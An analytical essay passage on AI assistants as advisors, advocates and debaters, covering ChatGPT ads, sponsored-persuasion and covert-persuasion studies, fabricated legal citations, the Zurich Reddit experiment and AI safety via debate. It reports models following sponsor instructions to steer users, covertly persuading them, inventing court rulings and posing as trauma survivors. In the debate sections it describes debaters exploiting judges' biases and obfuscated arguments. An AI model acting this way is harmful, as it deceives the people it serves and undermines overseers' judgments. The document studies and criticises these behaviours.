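An advisor can also fail because someone else is paying. In February 2026, OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT for US adults on the free version or the cheapest subscription. By October, according to *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*, more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns, and the ads were available in 89 countries. Google had already extended advertising to its AI-written search summaries on desktop computers in May 2025.

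According to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), ChatGPT matches ads to the topic of the conversation, the user's past chats and their responses to earlier ads. Someone looking for recipes might see an ad for a meal kit. Osmundson (2026), in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*, reports that a custom language model infers what the user wants from several messages and runs the auction for the ad space.

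OpenAI set out its promises in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026). Ads must not influence answers, and OpenAI labels them and keeps them separate. Advertisers do not see conversations and receive only overall figures such as the number of clicks. During the test, OpenAI ruled out showing ads to users under 18 or near sensitive topics such as health, mental health and politics. It also kept its more expensive subscriptions free of ads, and let people on the free version turn ads off if they accepted fewer messages.

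If OpenAI keeps these promises, its ads resemble those in a newspaper, where readers can tell ads from articles. Sally would see no ad beside her question about tablets. The promise about answers matters most, because a user can ignore a labeled box under an answer but can't remove a bias from the answer itself. That promise is also the hardest for outsiders to check, since they can't see the model's instructions or the company's records.

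OpenAI has also suggested that users may soon be able to ask questions through an ad before deciding whether to buy. That could be useful, but the user would then be talking to an advisor and a salesperson in the same window, and would always need to know which of them was answering.

### What a sponsored answer can do

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, tested what happens when the separation breaks down. They asked 2,012 regular eBook readers to choose a book from a real catalog, using either a search page or a chatbot that ran on one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers had randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored, so a person choosing at random would pick one about 20% of the time. The last column of the table shows how accurately participants could name the promoted books afterward,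 with a score of zero for those who noticed no bias.

| What participants used | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in naming promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that showed sponsored books first but described them neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to promote sponsored books | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
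| Chatbot with instructions to promote them and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Merely moving to a chatbot made no significant difference. Persuasion by the chatbot nearly tripled the share of sponsored choices, and the warning and labels did not significantly reduce it. Hiding the persuasion made it weaker but much harder to notice.

The readers were not obviously worse off. They were about as likely as the others to keep their book instead of taking a dollar, and most of those who kept it did not change their minds when the researchers revealed the sponsorship. This offers limited reassurance because the sponsored books were chosen at random and so were on average no worse than the rest. A company, by contrast, may pay to promote a drug because doctors have little reason to recommend it.

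Models also seem willing to cooperate with such instructions. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) describes an earlier test in which most of 23 leading models recommended a sponsored flight at about twice the price after the business running them gently encouraged it. In the paper's own experiments, users of 12 models could counter such recommendations with a short request for a table. This helps only users who already suspect the recommendation. It would also help less with a choice between drugs, whose important differences are harder to compare than prices.

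Disclosure worked better in a political experiment. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports on conversations about 60 British policy proposals, chosen because chatbots had been persuasive on them before. Telling people that the chatbot intended to persuade them reduced its estimated effect on all 60 issues, while a simple label did little. A warning may be more useful to people when they have an opinion to defend than when they are choosing among books they have never read. Sally's question about her tablets is more like choosing a book, because she lacks the knowledge to correct for a bias even if she knows about it.

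### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

A company or a government might also want an assistant to promote a political view. OpenAI's Model Spec prohibits steering users with an agenda. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested how much a hidden agenda could influence users' political views by randomly assigning 3,160 people to three groups. The first group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The second used an ordinary chatbot. The third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

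Velez and colleagues found that eight weeks of covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single conversation with an openly persuasive chatbot moved them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, these effects equal 1 and 21 percentage points. They conclude that experiments with openly persuasive chatbots probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force anyone into such a conversation.

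The open conversation's advantage may shrink with time. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), the effect of talking to a persuasive AI fell from 12.9 percentage points to 1.9 when researchers followed up months later. Still, the finding is good evidence that an assistant could not easily change its users' politics by slipping arguments into everyday conversations.

It is weaker evidence about advice. Most people probably don't often discuss economic policy with a chatbot, so the covert arguments may have had few chances to come up. Sally brings up her tablets herself, while she is deciding what to do. The book buyers were in the same position, and even hidden persuasion raised the rate at which they chose sponsored books by 14 percentage points compared with the neutral chatbot.

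A small effect doesn't excuse the attempt either. Sally relies on an advisor to serve her aims, and an advisor that secretly works for someone else has failed her even if she ignores its advice.

### Should an assistant recommend or only inform?

Doctors disagree about whether to recommend a treatment or only explain the choices, and the same question arises for AI assistants. There are additional reasons for an assistant not to recommend. It may lack a fact that would change its answer, and Jones and colleagues' results suggest that people without feedback will follow a bad recommendation as readily as a good one. A popular assistant may also repeat the same mistake to millions of people, whereas a doctor who repeats a mistake affects only her own patients.

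On the other hand, Bean and colleagues' study shows that people can use a knowledgeable assistant and still not learn what they need. Someone with chest pain needs to be told to call an ambulance, and a balanced overview of possible causes could delay her.

An assistant that only gives information can also influence opinions. *The AI's Poker Face* (2026) reports an experiment in which people talked with voice assistants about an issue and placed their opinion on a scale from "not far enough" to "too far". Compared with a control group, an assistant that argued for "not far enough" moved opinions 0.96 points toward that side, and one that argued for "too far" moved them 0.38 points toward the other. An assistant with no instructions to steer still moved them 0.37 points toward "not far enough". Perhaps the facts favored that side, but a company can't assume that its assistant has no influence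 just because it never states a view.

Sally's question shows what each policy would mean in practice. An assistant that only informs would explain that the tablets may be keeping her readings normal, that they can cause tiredness, and that stopping suddenly can be dangerous, especially for someone with heart disease. It would add that her doctor could lower the dose, change the drug or help her come off it gradually. Then it would leave the decision to her, because only she knows how much the tiredness bothers her. But she might miss the most urgent point, the danger of stopping suddenly, because it is one item among several.

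An assistant that makes recommendations would first tell her not to stop the tablets on her own and to ask her doctor about a change, then give the reason and mention the alternatives. This advice is easier to act on. The assistant would go too far if it also told her which drug to take instead, without knowing what else she takes or why her doctor chose a beta blocker.

Her question contains two decisions. The evidence clearly favors one answer on whether to stop suddenly, so the assistant should recommend that answer plainly. Whether to stay on this drug for years depends on her medical history and on what she is willing to put up with, so the assistant should ask questions, set out the options, and keep any recommendation tentative.

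Sally can also have a say in how much guidance she gets. Engelsma points out that every choice of treatment involves a "meta-decision" about how to inform the patient and how much influence the physician should have. Doctors often settle this by habit, but an assistant can ask whether she wants an opinion or just the facts. If she wants just the facts, it can withhold its view of the long-term treatment, but it should still tell her not to stop the tablets suddenly.

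## AI assistants as advocates

An AI assistant acts as an advocate when it makes the best case for one side on behalf of a user or a business, as when Sally asks it for a letter to persuade her landlord to act on John's barking dog. The people it is trying to persuade are usually absent from the conversation. Sally's landlord can't ask the assistant what she told it, and he never learns what she wanted left out of the letter.

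When an AI assistant writes a letter for Sally to send to her landlord, its position is like a speechwriter's. Sally will sign the letter, so the landlord can question her about it. A property company might instead let an AI system reply to tenants' complaints and persuade the tenants to withdraw them. That system addresses its audience directly, and nobody at the company reads its messages before the tenants do.

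### Who bears the advocate's duties?

Goodwin's chapter in Blair and Tindale draws on the codes of two professions whose members are normally personally responsible for an advocate's duties. When an AI system does some of the work, several parties have to share those duties. The table lists who we suggest should be responsible for each one.

| Duty | A person presents the AI's draft | The AI addresses the audience |
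|---|---|---|
| Vigor | The maker, by building a model that will argue a side; the user, by supplying the facts | The business, which decides how hard to press |
| No known falsehood | The user | The business, for what it tells the system to say |
| Support for claims | The user, who can check the draft | The business, which has to check in advance |
| Protection of the forum | The user; the maker, by refusing some requests | The business; the maker, by refusing some requests |
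| Openness | The user, by signing | The business, by revealing whom the system speaks for |

Arguing vigorously looks like the easiest duty for a model, which fails at it only if it qualifies Sally's letter so heavily that John could use it against her. But a strong case also requires knowing its weak points, and clients tell lawyers about these because the conversation is confidential. According to i24NEWS's *Courtroom 'hallucinations'* (2026), a federal court in New York ruled that conversations with chatbots are not privileged. Someone who tells a chatbot about a weakness in her case may therefore be creating evidence for her opponent.

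The ban on known falsehoods is harder to apply. Suppose the assistant writes that the dog woke Sally 40 times last month, although she never mentioned a number. She can see that the figure is made up, and if she signs anyway, she has broken the rule. But if the assistant invents a court ruling on noisy pets, Sally may believe it is real. It is unclear whether a model "knows" that such a ruling is fake, so the landlord could receive a false claim that nobody knew was false.

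The duty to have support for every claim therefore matters more for AI advocates than for human ones, who rarely invent a ruling by accident. Sally can check the dates against her own notes and look up the ruling. But nobody checks the replies to the tenants' complaints, so the property company should limit its system to claims it has verified beforehand.

A human advocate protects the forum mainly by not bribing or threatening anyone in it. An AI system makes it easy to do another kind of damage. If the property company had its system post 200 reviews by invented tenants, people looking for an apartment could no longer learn anything from the reviews. The company would be to blame, but the system's maker can also train it to refuse such a request.

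Sally meets the duty of openness by signing her letter. The landlord then knows whose case it is and whom to question, so he hardly needs to know who or what drafted it. But a tenant chatting with the company's system has to know that it speaks for the company. Telling her only that it is an AI is not enough, because she may still take it for a neutral helper.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic allow

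Both companies let their models write one-sided texts on request. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025 version) lists examples of requests a model should fulfill, including an argument for limiting buildings to three stories, a critique of OpenAI for keeping its models closed, and a reply to someone who thinks taxes are bad and wants to be talked out of it. OpenAI comments that it allows most persuasion on request. A user can even ask for an argument that Stalin was a good leader. OpenAI's sample answer provides one but mentions that his regime caused millions of deaths.

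OpenAI revised these rules in August 2026. The changes listed in its *Model Release Notes* concern matters such as teenagers and unsupported premises, not one-sided writing. OpenAI explains its general attitude in *Our approach to the Model Spec*, saying that if it trained models to choose which instructions to obey based on the company's own view of what is good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level."

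OpenAI is more permissive about falsehood than the legal profession. By default, its models should not mislead users or third parties, either by saying something untrue or by leaving out something important. But a developer or user can override this with an explicit instruction. OpenAI's examples include made-up government statistics for a satirical article, which is a good reason for the exception. A lawyer has no such exception, even if her client insists. OpenAI instead warns that using a model's output to mislead others may violate its usage policies, which in effect leaves much of this duty to the people who give the instructions.

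It also lets developers give a model a fixed point of view. In one of its examples, a developer tells the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action, and OpenAI acknowledges that the user may not know about this instruction. Another rule forbids a model to apply such instructions without saying so if that would mislead the user, but it exempts instructions that the developer has explicitly marked as confidential. That exemption is too wide for advocacy. Even if a business has good reasons to keep the wording of its instructions secret, they don't justify hiding which side the system is on.

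Anthropic justifies one-sided writing through its account of honesty. *Claude's Constitution* (2026) applies the requirement of honesty to sincere assertions, which a speaker puts forward as her own view. Someone who asks for a persuasive essay knows she is getting one side's case, so Claude is not assuring her that the case is right and is not lying to her. In *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, thezvi mentions Anthropic's term for such statements, "performative assertions", and gives playing devil's advocate as an example.

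As Goodwin points out, a legal advocate similarly does not commit herself to believing what she argues, and American lawyers are not even allowed to vouch personally for their clients. Everyone in the courtroom understands this.

The excuse depends on that shared understanding, so the essay's readers must share it too. Sally's landlord understands that a tenant's letter gives the tenant's side. If she presented the same text as the findings of an independent expert on dogs, the assistant still would not have lied to her, but the text would deceive him. The excuse also applies better to the letter's argument than to its facts. Sally knows that the assistant may not agree with the letter's conclusion, but she has no reason to suspect that it invented the ruling.

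### Invented citations in court

Courts provide the best evidence of what happens when people use AI to argue for them, because judges write down what went wrong. Language models sometimes produce convincing references to cases that do not exist. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a New York case from June 2023, two lawyers relied on cases that ChatGPT had invented. The judge imposed a $5,000 penalty and found that they had acted in bad faith, partly because they had consciously avoided learning the truth.

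Citing an invented case is a failed appeal to authority, because the authority does not exist. It also obstructs the discussion, since the other side has to search for the case before it can answer, and the judge has to spend time on that search instead of the dispute. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) describes judges complaining of this.

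Willison (2025), a blogger, recalls hoping that publicity about an early case would stop other lawyers from making the same mistake, but it did not. In April 2025, Damien Charlotin, who teaches law in Paris, began a database of cases involving AI hallucinations in legal filings. It had 116 cases from 12 countries that May and 712 by late December. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports a total of 2,334 on November 23, 2026. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) reports that a separate British tracker had reached 100 confirmed or suspected cases by October.

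The problem may have peaked. Charlotin logged 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the first part of the fourth. He attributes the decline largely to better models and tools, but some of it may reflect delays in finding cases. Subtracting the quarterly figures from the total leaves 944 cases from before 2026, about 230 more than the database held near the end of 2025. He evidently finds many cases late, so the counts for recent quarters may still grow.

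Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, analyzed the database in October 2026 and found 1,492 American cases, of which 885 involved people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers. Not every case led to a punishment, and only 116 of the lawyers' cases carried a professional sanction. In the lawyers' cases that involved money, the median amount was $3,000 and the largest was $110,204.

Charlotin thinks there are not many cases, all things considered. His database can't show whether he is right, because it includes only cases in which a court noticed and discussed the problem. People are also most likely to notice the problem in court, where an opposing lawyer has the motive and skill to look up a citation. A landlord who receives a letter citing an invented ruling may believe it.

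Judges have mostly responded by holding the person who files a document responsible for everything in it. Under the American federal rules, that is the lawyer who signs. Using a specialized product does not excuse the lawyer. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which research tools made for lawyers hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%. In *Farris*, a federal appeals court warned in April 2026 that the risk remains even with tools from trusted legal publishers.

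Penalties range from warnings to the loss of a case or a practice:

- A federal judge barred a California lawyer from representing the plaintiffs in an insurance dispute and ordered him to pay up to $10,000 of the other side's costs, as Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'* reports. His clients also paid for his mistake, since they lost their lawyer.
- New Mexico's highest court fined a lawyer whose appeal in a murder case contained police testimony that ChatGPT had made up, according to The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal*. Here the invention concerned the facts rather than the law.
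- In Ontario, a lawyer has to pay the profession's regulator $31,150 in costs. An expert in Law Times' *Lawyer who used AI-fabricated citations hit with $31,150 in costs to LSO* (2026) calls this the highest such figure in Canada.

Courts also look at what lawyers do once someone has found the error. In *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, the case with the largest penalty, lawyers deleted the invented cases from their filing but kept the statements about the law that those cases had supported. The judge called this a cover-up. In pragma-dialectical terms, the lawyers were evading the burden of proof, because they had removed the only reasons for their claims. In *Fletcher v. Experian*, an appeals court fined a lawyer $2,500 and wrote that it would probably have been more lenient if she had accepted responsibility.

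Bar associations and rule-makers have tried to prevent errors as well as punish them. The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 requires lawyers who manage a firm to set clear policies on AI. Under the opinion, how much checking is needed depends on the tool and the task. One state has changed its court rules to require that filings include a verification that the authorities they cite exist. The federal appeals court that decided *Fletcher* considered a special certificate for AI use but declined to adopt one. The certificate may have been unnecessary, since a lawyer who signs a filing is already responsible for its citations.

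### The avatar in New York

In all these cases a person presented what a machine had written. In March 2025, Jerome Dewald tried to have an AI-generated avatar present his argument instead. He was representing himself in an employment dispute before a New York appeals court, and thought the avatar would speak more fluently than he could. The court had given him permission to show a video, which began with a well-dressed young man addressing the judges. One of them, Sallie Manzanet-Daniels, asked whether the man was Dewald's lawyer. Dewald replied that he had generated the man with AI. She had the video stopped and told Dewald she did not appreciate being misled. He then argued the case himself, and later apologized.

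Dewald did nothing wrong in wanting to speak well, and he was still there to answer for his case. But he wasn't open with the judges. They had agreed to a video without knowing who or what would appear in it, so they couldn't tell whom they were listening to. They might also have had reason to refuse any video, even one of Dewald himself, because a recording can't answer questions and judges use oral argument to test a case.

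### Can an AI system owe anyone anything?

On Goodwin's account, people listen to an advocate because she has openly taken on obligations and would suffer if she broke them. A lawyer could lose her license, and a public relations firm could lose its reputation. An AI system has neither, so it can write "I stand by every word of this" and lose nothing if the words are false. If it can't take on obligations, it can't give people this reason to listen.

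An AI's draft does little harm when a person presents it, because the obligations are hers. She doesn't need a law license. Courts have heard Dewald and many other people without one, and they still risk losing their case and paying costs. Somebody needs to have something to lose, and a judge ensures this by penalizing a lawyer for submitting ChatGPT's fabrications.

The objection is more serious when the system speaks for itself. A business can still commit itself through a machine, just as it can through a guarantee printed on a box, with no employee present. But it must then identify itself and accept responsibility for whatever the system tells people. If the property company promised a tenant new windows through its system and later blamed the promise on a software error, other tenants would be right to ignore the system.

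The maker's reputation is a poor substitute in practice. A model known for inventing cases would lose customers, but people often don't learn which model was responsible. Vaquill found that the database listed the tool only as "implied" or "unidentified" in 466 of the 587 American cases involving lawyers.

The judges in *Fletcher* cared whether the lawyer had been candid, because she had something to lose by admitting fault, which made her admission informative. This reasoning applies less easily to a model, which apologizes readily and loses nothing by it, so its apology is no sign that it will be more careful. The person or business behind the model has to find the cause and correct the claim with everyone who received it.

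### Advocacy without an opponent

One-sided speech is easier to excuse when someone is arguing the other side. The American Bar Association expects one lawyer's zeal to meet equal zeal from her opponent. Goodwin separates advocacy from propaganda on similar grounds, because in propaganda unequal power means that people hear only one message. Cheap advocacy might also leave people hearing only one message, without silencing anybody. Suppose the property company wants voters to repeal the town's limit on rent increases. It has an AI system write a different letter to each of 20,000 voters, while the tenants' association has three volunteers.

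Defenders of AI advocacy can reply that the volunteers have AI too, and for writing this is a good reply. Unlike the company, Sally could never afford a lawyer, but her letter may now be as well written as the company's. However, a model does not give the volunteers the company's mailing list, its information about each voter or its postage budget.

They can also point out that Goodwin does not require opponents to be equally strong, or even to compete directly, as long as other voices are present. Readers can protect themselves by discounting what an advocate tells them, but this has limits. A voter who assumes that the company has made its best case still doesn't know what the tenants would have answered. In the book-buying experiment, a warning and labels hardly changed what people chose.

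The main problem is that the volunteers can't answer 20,000 different letters they have never seen. If the company sent all 20,000 voters the same letter, the volunteers could get hold of a copy and answer it in the local newspaper. With different letters, the situation resembles a hearing at which only one side is present, where a lawyer must disclose the unfavorable facts because nobody else can. By the same reasoning, the company should either publish every version or include the main facts against its case in each letter.

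An AI developer can help by refusing some of this work. OpenAI's 2025 rules, as listed by thezvi, prohibit facilitating "the targeted manipulation of political views". But a request for a single letter may show no sign of manipulation. The company sending the letters knows how many there are and how they differ, so the duty to let the other side answer falls first on that company.

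## AI systems as debaters

Voters who receive the property company's letters may never hear how the tenants would have answered, whereas in a formal debate someone is there to answer. Suppose a debating club discusses whether landlords should ban dogs. A coin toss assigns the case for a ban to John, who is devoted to his dog, and the case against to Sally, whom the dog has kept awake for weeks. Each speaks for seven minutes and may reply to the other, and the audience votes on who argued better.

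### When one-sidedness is fair

John can fairly leave out how much company a dog gives a lonely person, because Sally can mention it a few minutes later and the audience knows he is arguing the side he drew. In a critical discussion he would have to give up his standpoint if she refuted it, but here he doesn't, because the audience decides the result. These rules give listeners two strong cases to compare, even if nobody in the room believes one of them.

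John may be one-sided only if listeners know that the club assigned the sides. Otherwise they will take him for a dog owner who has changed his mind. They also have to hear both speakers, and Sally needs enough time to reply and enough knowledge to see what is wrong with his case. Even then, John is free to choose only which facts he uses and how he presents them, so he may argue for a ban he opposes but may not falsely claim that a dog bit his daughter.

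Competitive debate has its own rules on the burden of proof. *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025) sets out typical rules for debates between language models: speakers must address every major opposing argument, an unanswered argument counts as conceded, and a late answer counts for less. These rules are fair when the speakers are evenly matched, since a speaker who had time to answer but did not do so probably had no good answer.

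When two copies of the same model debate, the copy assigned the position that the model believes may be more persuasive, an effect reported in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025). Assigning sides by coin toss can therefore give one copy an advantage. Organizers can correct for this by holding the debate twice and swapping the sides.

### AI against champion debaters

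Early AI systems could not match professional debaters' rhetoric. In *This House Debates AI*, Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) tested an older language model, Llama 3.1 405B, in 100 Oxford-style debates against 20 experienced human debaters. The model won 51.2% of the debates. Raters generally scored it higher than its opponents on clarity, confidence and formality, but no higher on evidence or originality.

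*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* reports a much larger comparison with newer models, covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In its first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a persuader, typically for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. Nobody told them whether the persuader was a person or an AI system. A control group chatted with an AI system about a non-political topic. The table shows how many points each group of human persuaders moved opinions, compared with the control group, and how many more points AI moved them.

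| Human persuaders | Preparation and incentives | Effect | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 random laypeople | No preparation; £10 for the top tenth | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 of the best performers in a tournament of 1,154 laypeople | Four days' notice; prizes of up to £1,000 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters, including four world champions | Chose the issues; about eight paid hours of research; the same prizes | 8.3 | 4.6 |
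| 19 professional canvassers | Seven days' notice; £140 an hour; the same prizes | 6.9 | 5.9 |

Forty-three of the debaters then spent about eight hours with a coaching tool that showed them what the AI would have written in their place. They improved by one point, which could be due to chance.

Limiting the AI reduced its advantage more than coaching the debaters did. It normally wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held it to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and it made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37. Across groups, the number of checkable claims closely predicted persuasion, and the researchers think this volume of information explains much of AI's advantage.

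The number of checkable claims can't be the whole explanation. The reported effect of coaching implies that coached debaters made fewer than five such claims per conversation, yet they were as persuasive as the restricted AI, which made 12.

The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants could hardly tell true claims from false ones, since the share of false claims was almost unrelated to how much they felt the persuader had made things up. Some models were more accurate than the human persuaders and others were far less accurate, so AI can win without falsehoods, though listeners won't penalize it for using them.

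In a fourth experiment, AI competed with 18 canvassers from a firm that had spent years raising money for Save the Children. Participants could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with the control group, AI raised the average gift by 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

None of these conversations was a full debate, because nobody prepared a case for the other side. They show how AI can affect a listener who has to find the objections alone. They also suggest that giving both sides equal time, as debaters expect, would remove much of AI's advantage.

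### The Change My View experiment

Change My View is a Reddit forum with 3.8 million members. People post an opinion they hold, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to any comment that changes their mind. According to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), the forum has extensive rules intended to keep discussions civil. The rules also prohibited undisclosed AI-generated comments.

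Between November 2024 and March 2025, a team at the University of Zurich posted such comments from dozens of accounts, as Willison recounts in *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*. The researchers read each comment first to check that it was not harmful. The Express Tribune's *University researchers run bot experiment on Reddit users without consent* puts the total at more than 1,700. The AI wrote some of them in the persona of a sexual assault survivor, a trauma counselor or a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*. The forum's moderators learned of the experiment only when the researchers told them (Ho, 2025).

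According to PC Gamer's *Outraged Redditors discover they have been subject to a secret chatbot experiment*, the comments were three to six times more persuasive than people's. Even if that figure is right, the AI didn't necessarily argue better, because an AI posing as a survivor can offer testimony that an honest commenter doesn't have.

The moderators called the experiment "psychological manipulation", as Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments* reports. Reddit's chief lawyer, Ben Lee, called it "improper and highly unethical" and said the company was considering legal action, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. The university stood by its approval of the study but gave the principal investigator a warning. It also said it was investigating and that the results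 would not be published.

The moderators did not object to research in general. They had helped more than a dozen academic teams and, according to 404 Media, accepted an experiment in which OpenAI used an offline archive of the forum. Comparing the Zurich study with the OpenAI experiment and two hypothetical versions helps to distinguish the norms involved.

| Version | Forum's rule on AI | Rules of critical discussion | Research ethics |
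|---|---|---|---|
| What the researchers did | Broken | Broken | Broken: no consent |
| Undisclosed AI comments with sound arguments and no invented identities | Broken | Kept | Broken: no consent |
| Researchers writing comments themselves under invented identities | Kept | Broken | Broken: no consent |
| A test on archived posts | Kept | Kept | Much less of a problem, since it deceives nobody |

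A good argument for lower taxes is just as good if a machine wrote it, and readers can test it in the same way. An invented identity, however, serves as evidence. Someone who falsely says she works with trauma patients claims authority she doesn't have. Pretending to be a survivor also discourages criticism, since few people want to cross-examine one.

The researchers could not excuse this by saying that debaters often argue for views they don't hold. Forum users had no way of knowing that anyone had assigned these comments a side, and even competitive debaters may not make up their life stories.

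Disclosure alone would not have guaranteed a reasonable discussion. For *Ronaldo's a poser!*, Zeng, Shi and colleagues (2025) set up a small forum where soccer fans debated with ChatGPT's help. Participants asked ChatGPT for aggressive replies, and their posts contained hasty generalizations, straw men and personal attacks.

### Debate as a way of finding the truth

AI systems can also debate each other. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed this as a way to train AI systems on questions that are too hard for people to judge directly. Two AI systems each give an answer, then take turns making short statements to convince a human judge, and training rewards the winner.

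The proposal depends on the claim that in such a debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." Irving and colleagues illustrate the idea with a question about where to go on vacation. One debater recommends Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the traveler's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge needs to know only enough to settle the last point in dispute, not everything about both places.

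To see why this could work, suppose Alice claims there are 26 prime numbers up to 100, when there are 25.

1. Alice has to split her total. She says that 15 of the primes are no greater than 50 and 11 are greater.
2. The judge checks that 15 and 11 make 26. Since the total is wrong, at least one part must be wrong too, and Bob points to the 11.
3. Alice splits that part in the same way, and Bob again points to the half with the error.
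4. After at most seven splits, they disagree about a single number, such as 91. Bob points out that it is 7 × 13, and the judge can check this.

About 20 splits would be enough for a million numbers. With perfect debaters, a judge who can make only quick checks (in "polynomial time") could reach the right answer to any problem in the complexity class PSPACE, which probably includes far harder problems than the judge could solve alone. Irving and colleagues present this as an analogy, because human judges make mistakes that an algorithm doesn't.

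The first results with language models were encouraging. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues had two copies of a model defend different answers to a question about a science fiction story. The judge could not read the story, but the debaters could quote it, and a tool marked which quotations were genuine. The debaters spoke simultaneously for three rounds, using at most 150 words each per round.

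Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time after a debate between AI systems, compared with 60% without help and 78% after questioning a single AI "consultant" that defended one answer. For AI judges, the corresponding figures were 76%, 48% and 54%. AI judges also became more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive, but less accurate when the consultant was. This is good evidence for the right of reply, since persuasive skill helped these judges only when an opponent could respond.

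The quotation tool mattered because a debater in such experiments may lie as well as select facts. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) includes instructions telling an AI judge that a consultant doesn't choose its position, defends the wrong one half the time and may lie to win. The judge should therefore trust only verified quotations. Permission to lie would be indefensible in a debating club, but it does little harm if the judge believes only what the speaker can document.

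### When the judge goes wrong

The judges in Khan and colleagues' study didn't have the story, but the debaters could supply parts of it. Often a judge has all the evidence but lacks the skill to assess it. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested debate under this condition, using programming and logic problems. One model proposed a solution, another criticized or endorsed it, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. Adding the critic helped in three of five combinations of models, mostly because judges accepted fewer wrong solutions. It had no effect in the other two, where the critic was hardly better than the judge at recognizing errors. Those judges also tended to summarize the critic's objections instead of checking them.

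In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested human judges on questions about little-known science and technology. The judges chose the true statement 41.3% of the time before reading a debate and 57.6% afterward. A single consultant did not help them. The improvement is real but less impressive than it looks, because the judges started below the 50% expected from guessing and ended not far above it. Results for AI judges were mixed. GPT-5.2 improved from about 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, although that drop could be due to chance.

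Debaters can also exploit weaknesses in the judge. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, asked 369 people to read a debate about a detective story and decide who was guilty. In most of the debates, one side used jargon, fallacies, extra length, or repeated appeals to what readers had learned first. These tactics moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points toward the side that used them, whether or not it was right. The study included only debates in which the tactic had swayed at least one AI judge, so the figure may be too high for typical debates. Speaking order had a larger effect, with participants right 63% of the time when the side with the true culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second.

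Even a perfectly fair judge can't help a debater who knows a conclusion is false but can't tell why. If Alice supported her false total with hundreds of plausible steps instead of a count that she had to split, Bob might be unable to find the false one. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) calls this the *obfuscated arguments problem*, in which one debater can easily produce a dishonest argument that the other can't efficiently refute.

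A debate can reach the correct verdict and still involve manipulation. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, point out that a debater can usually win with many different sets of true claims. In a debate between two AI systems about whether a bridge is safe, the winner could be right about the bridge and still choose facts that make one builder look careless, even though nobody had asked about the builder. In their mathematical model, each round may convey very little of this extra information, but the total can grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

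### Changing the rules for unequal debaters

Debating rules are designed for speakers who tire at similar rates and know similar amounts. If Sally debated an AI system about dogs in apartments, equal speaking time would offset the AI's stamina and speed but not its knowledge. The AI could cite a dozen studies in seven minutes, and she could not check them before her reply. Under the usual rules, she would then have conceded most of its case.

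The rule about unanswered arguments should therefore change first. A judge could count an argument as conceded only if the opponent had a fair chance to check it. The rules could also require the AI system to hand over its sources in advance and name the few arguments its case depends on. It might then choose the arguments that Sally is least able to answer, so she would need help as well as time. An AI system of her own would make the debate more equal, but the audience would then face the same difficulties as the judges in the experiments.

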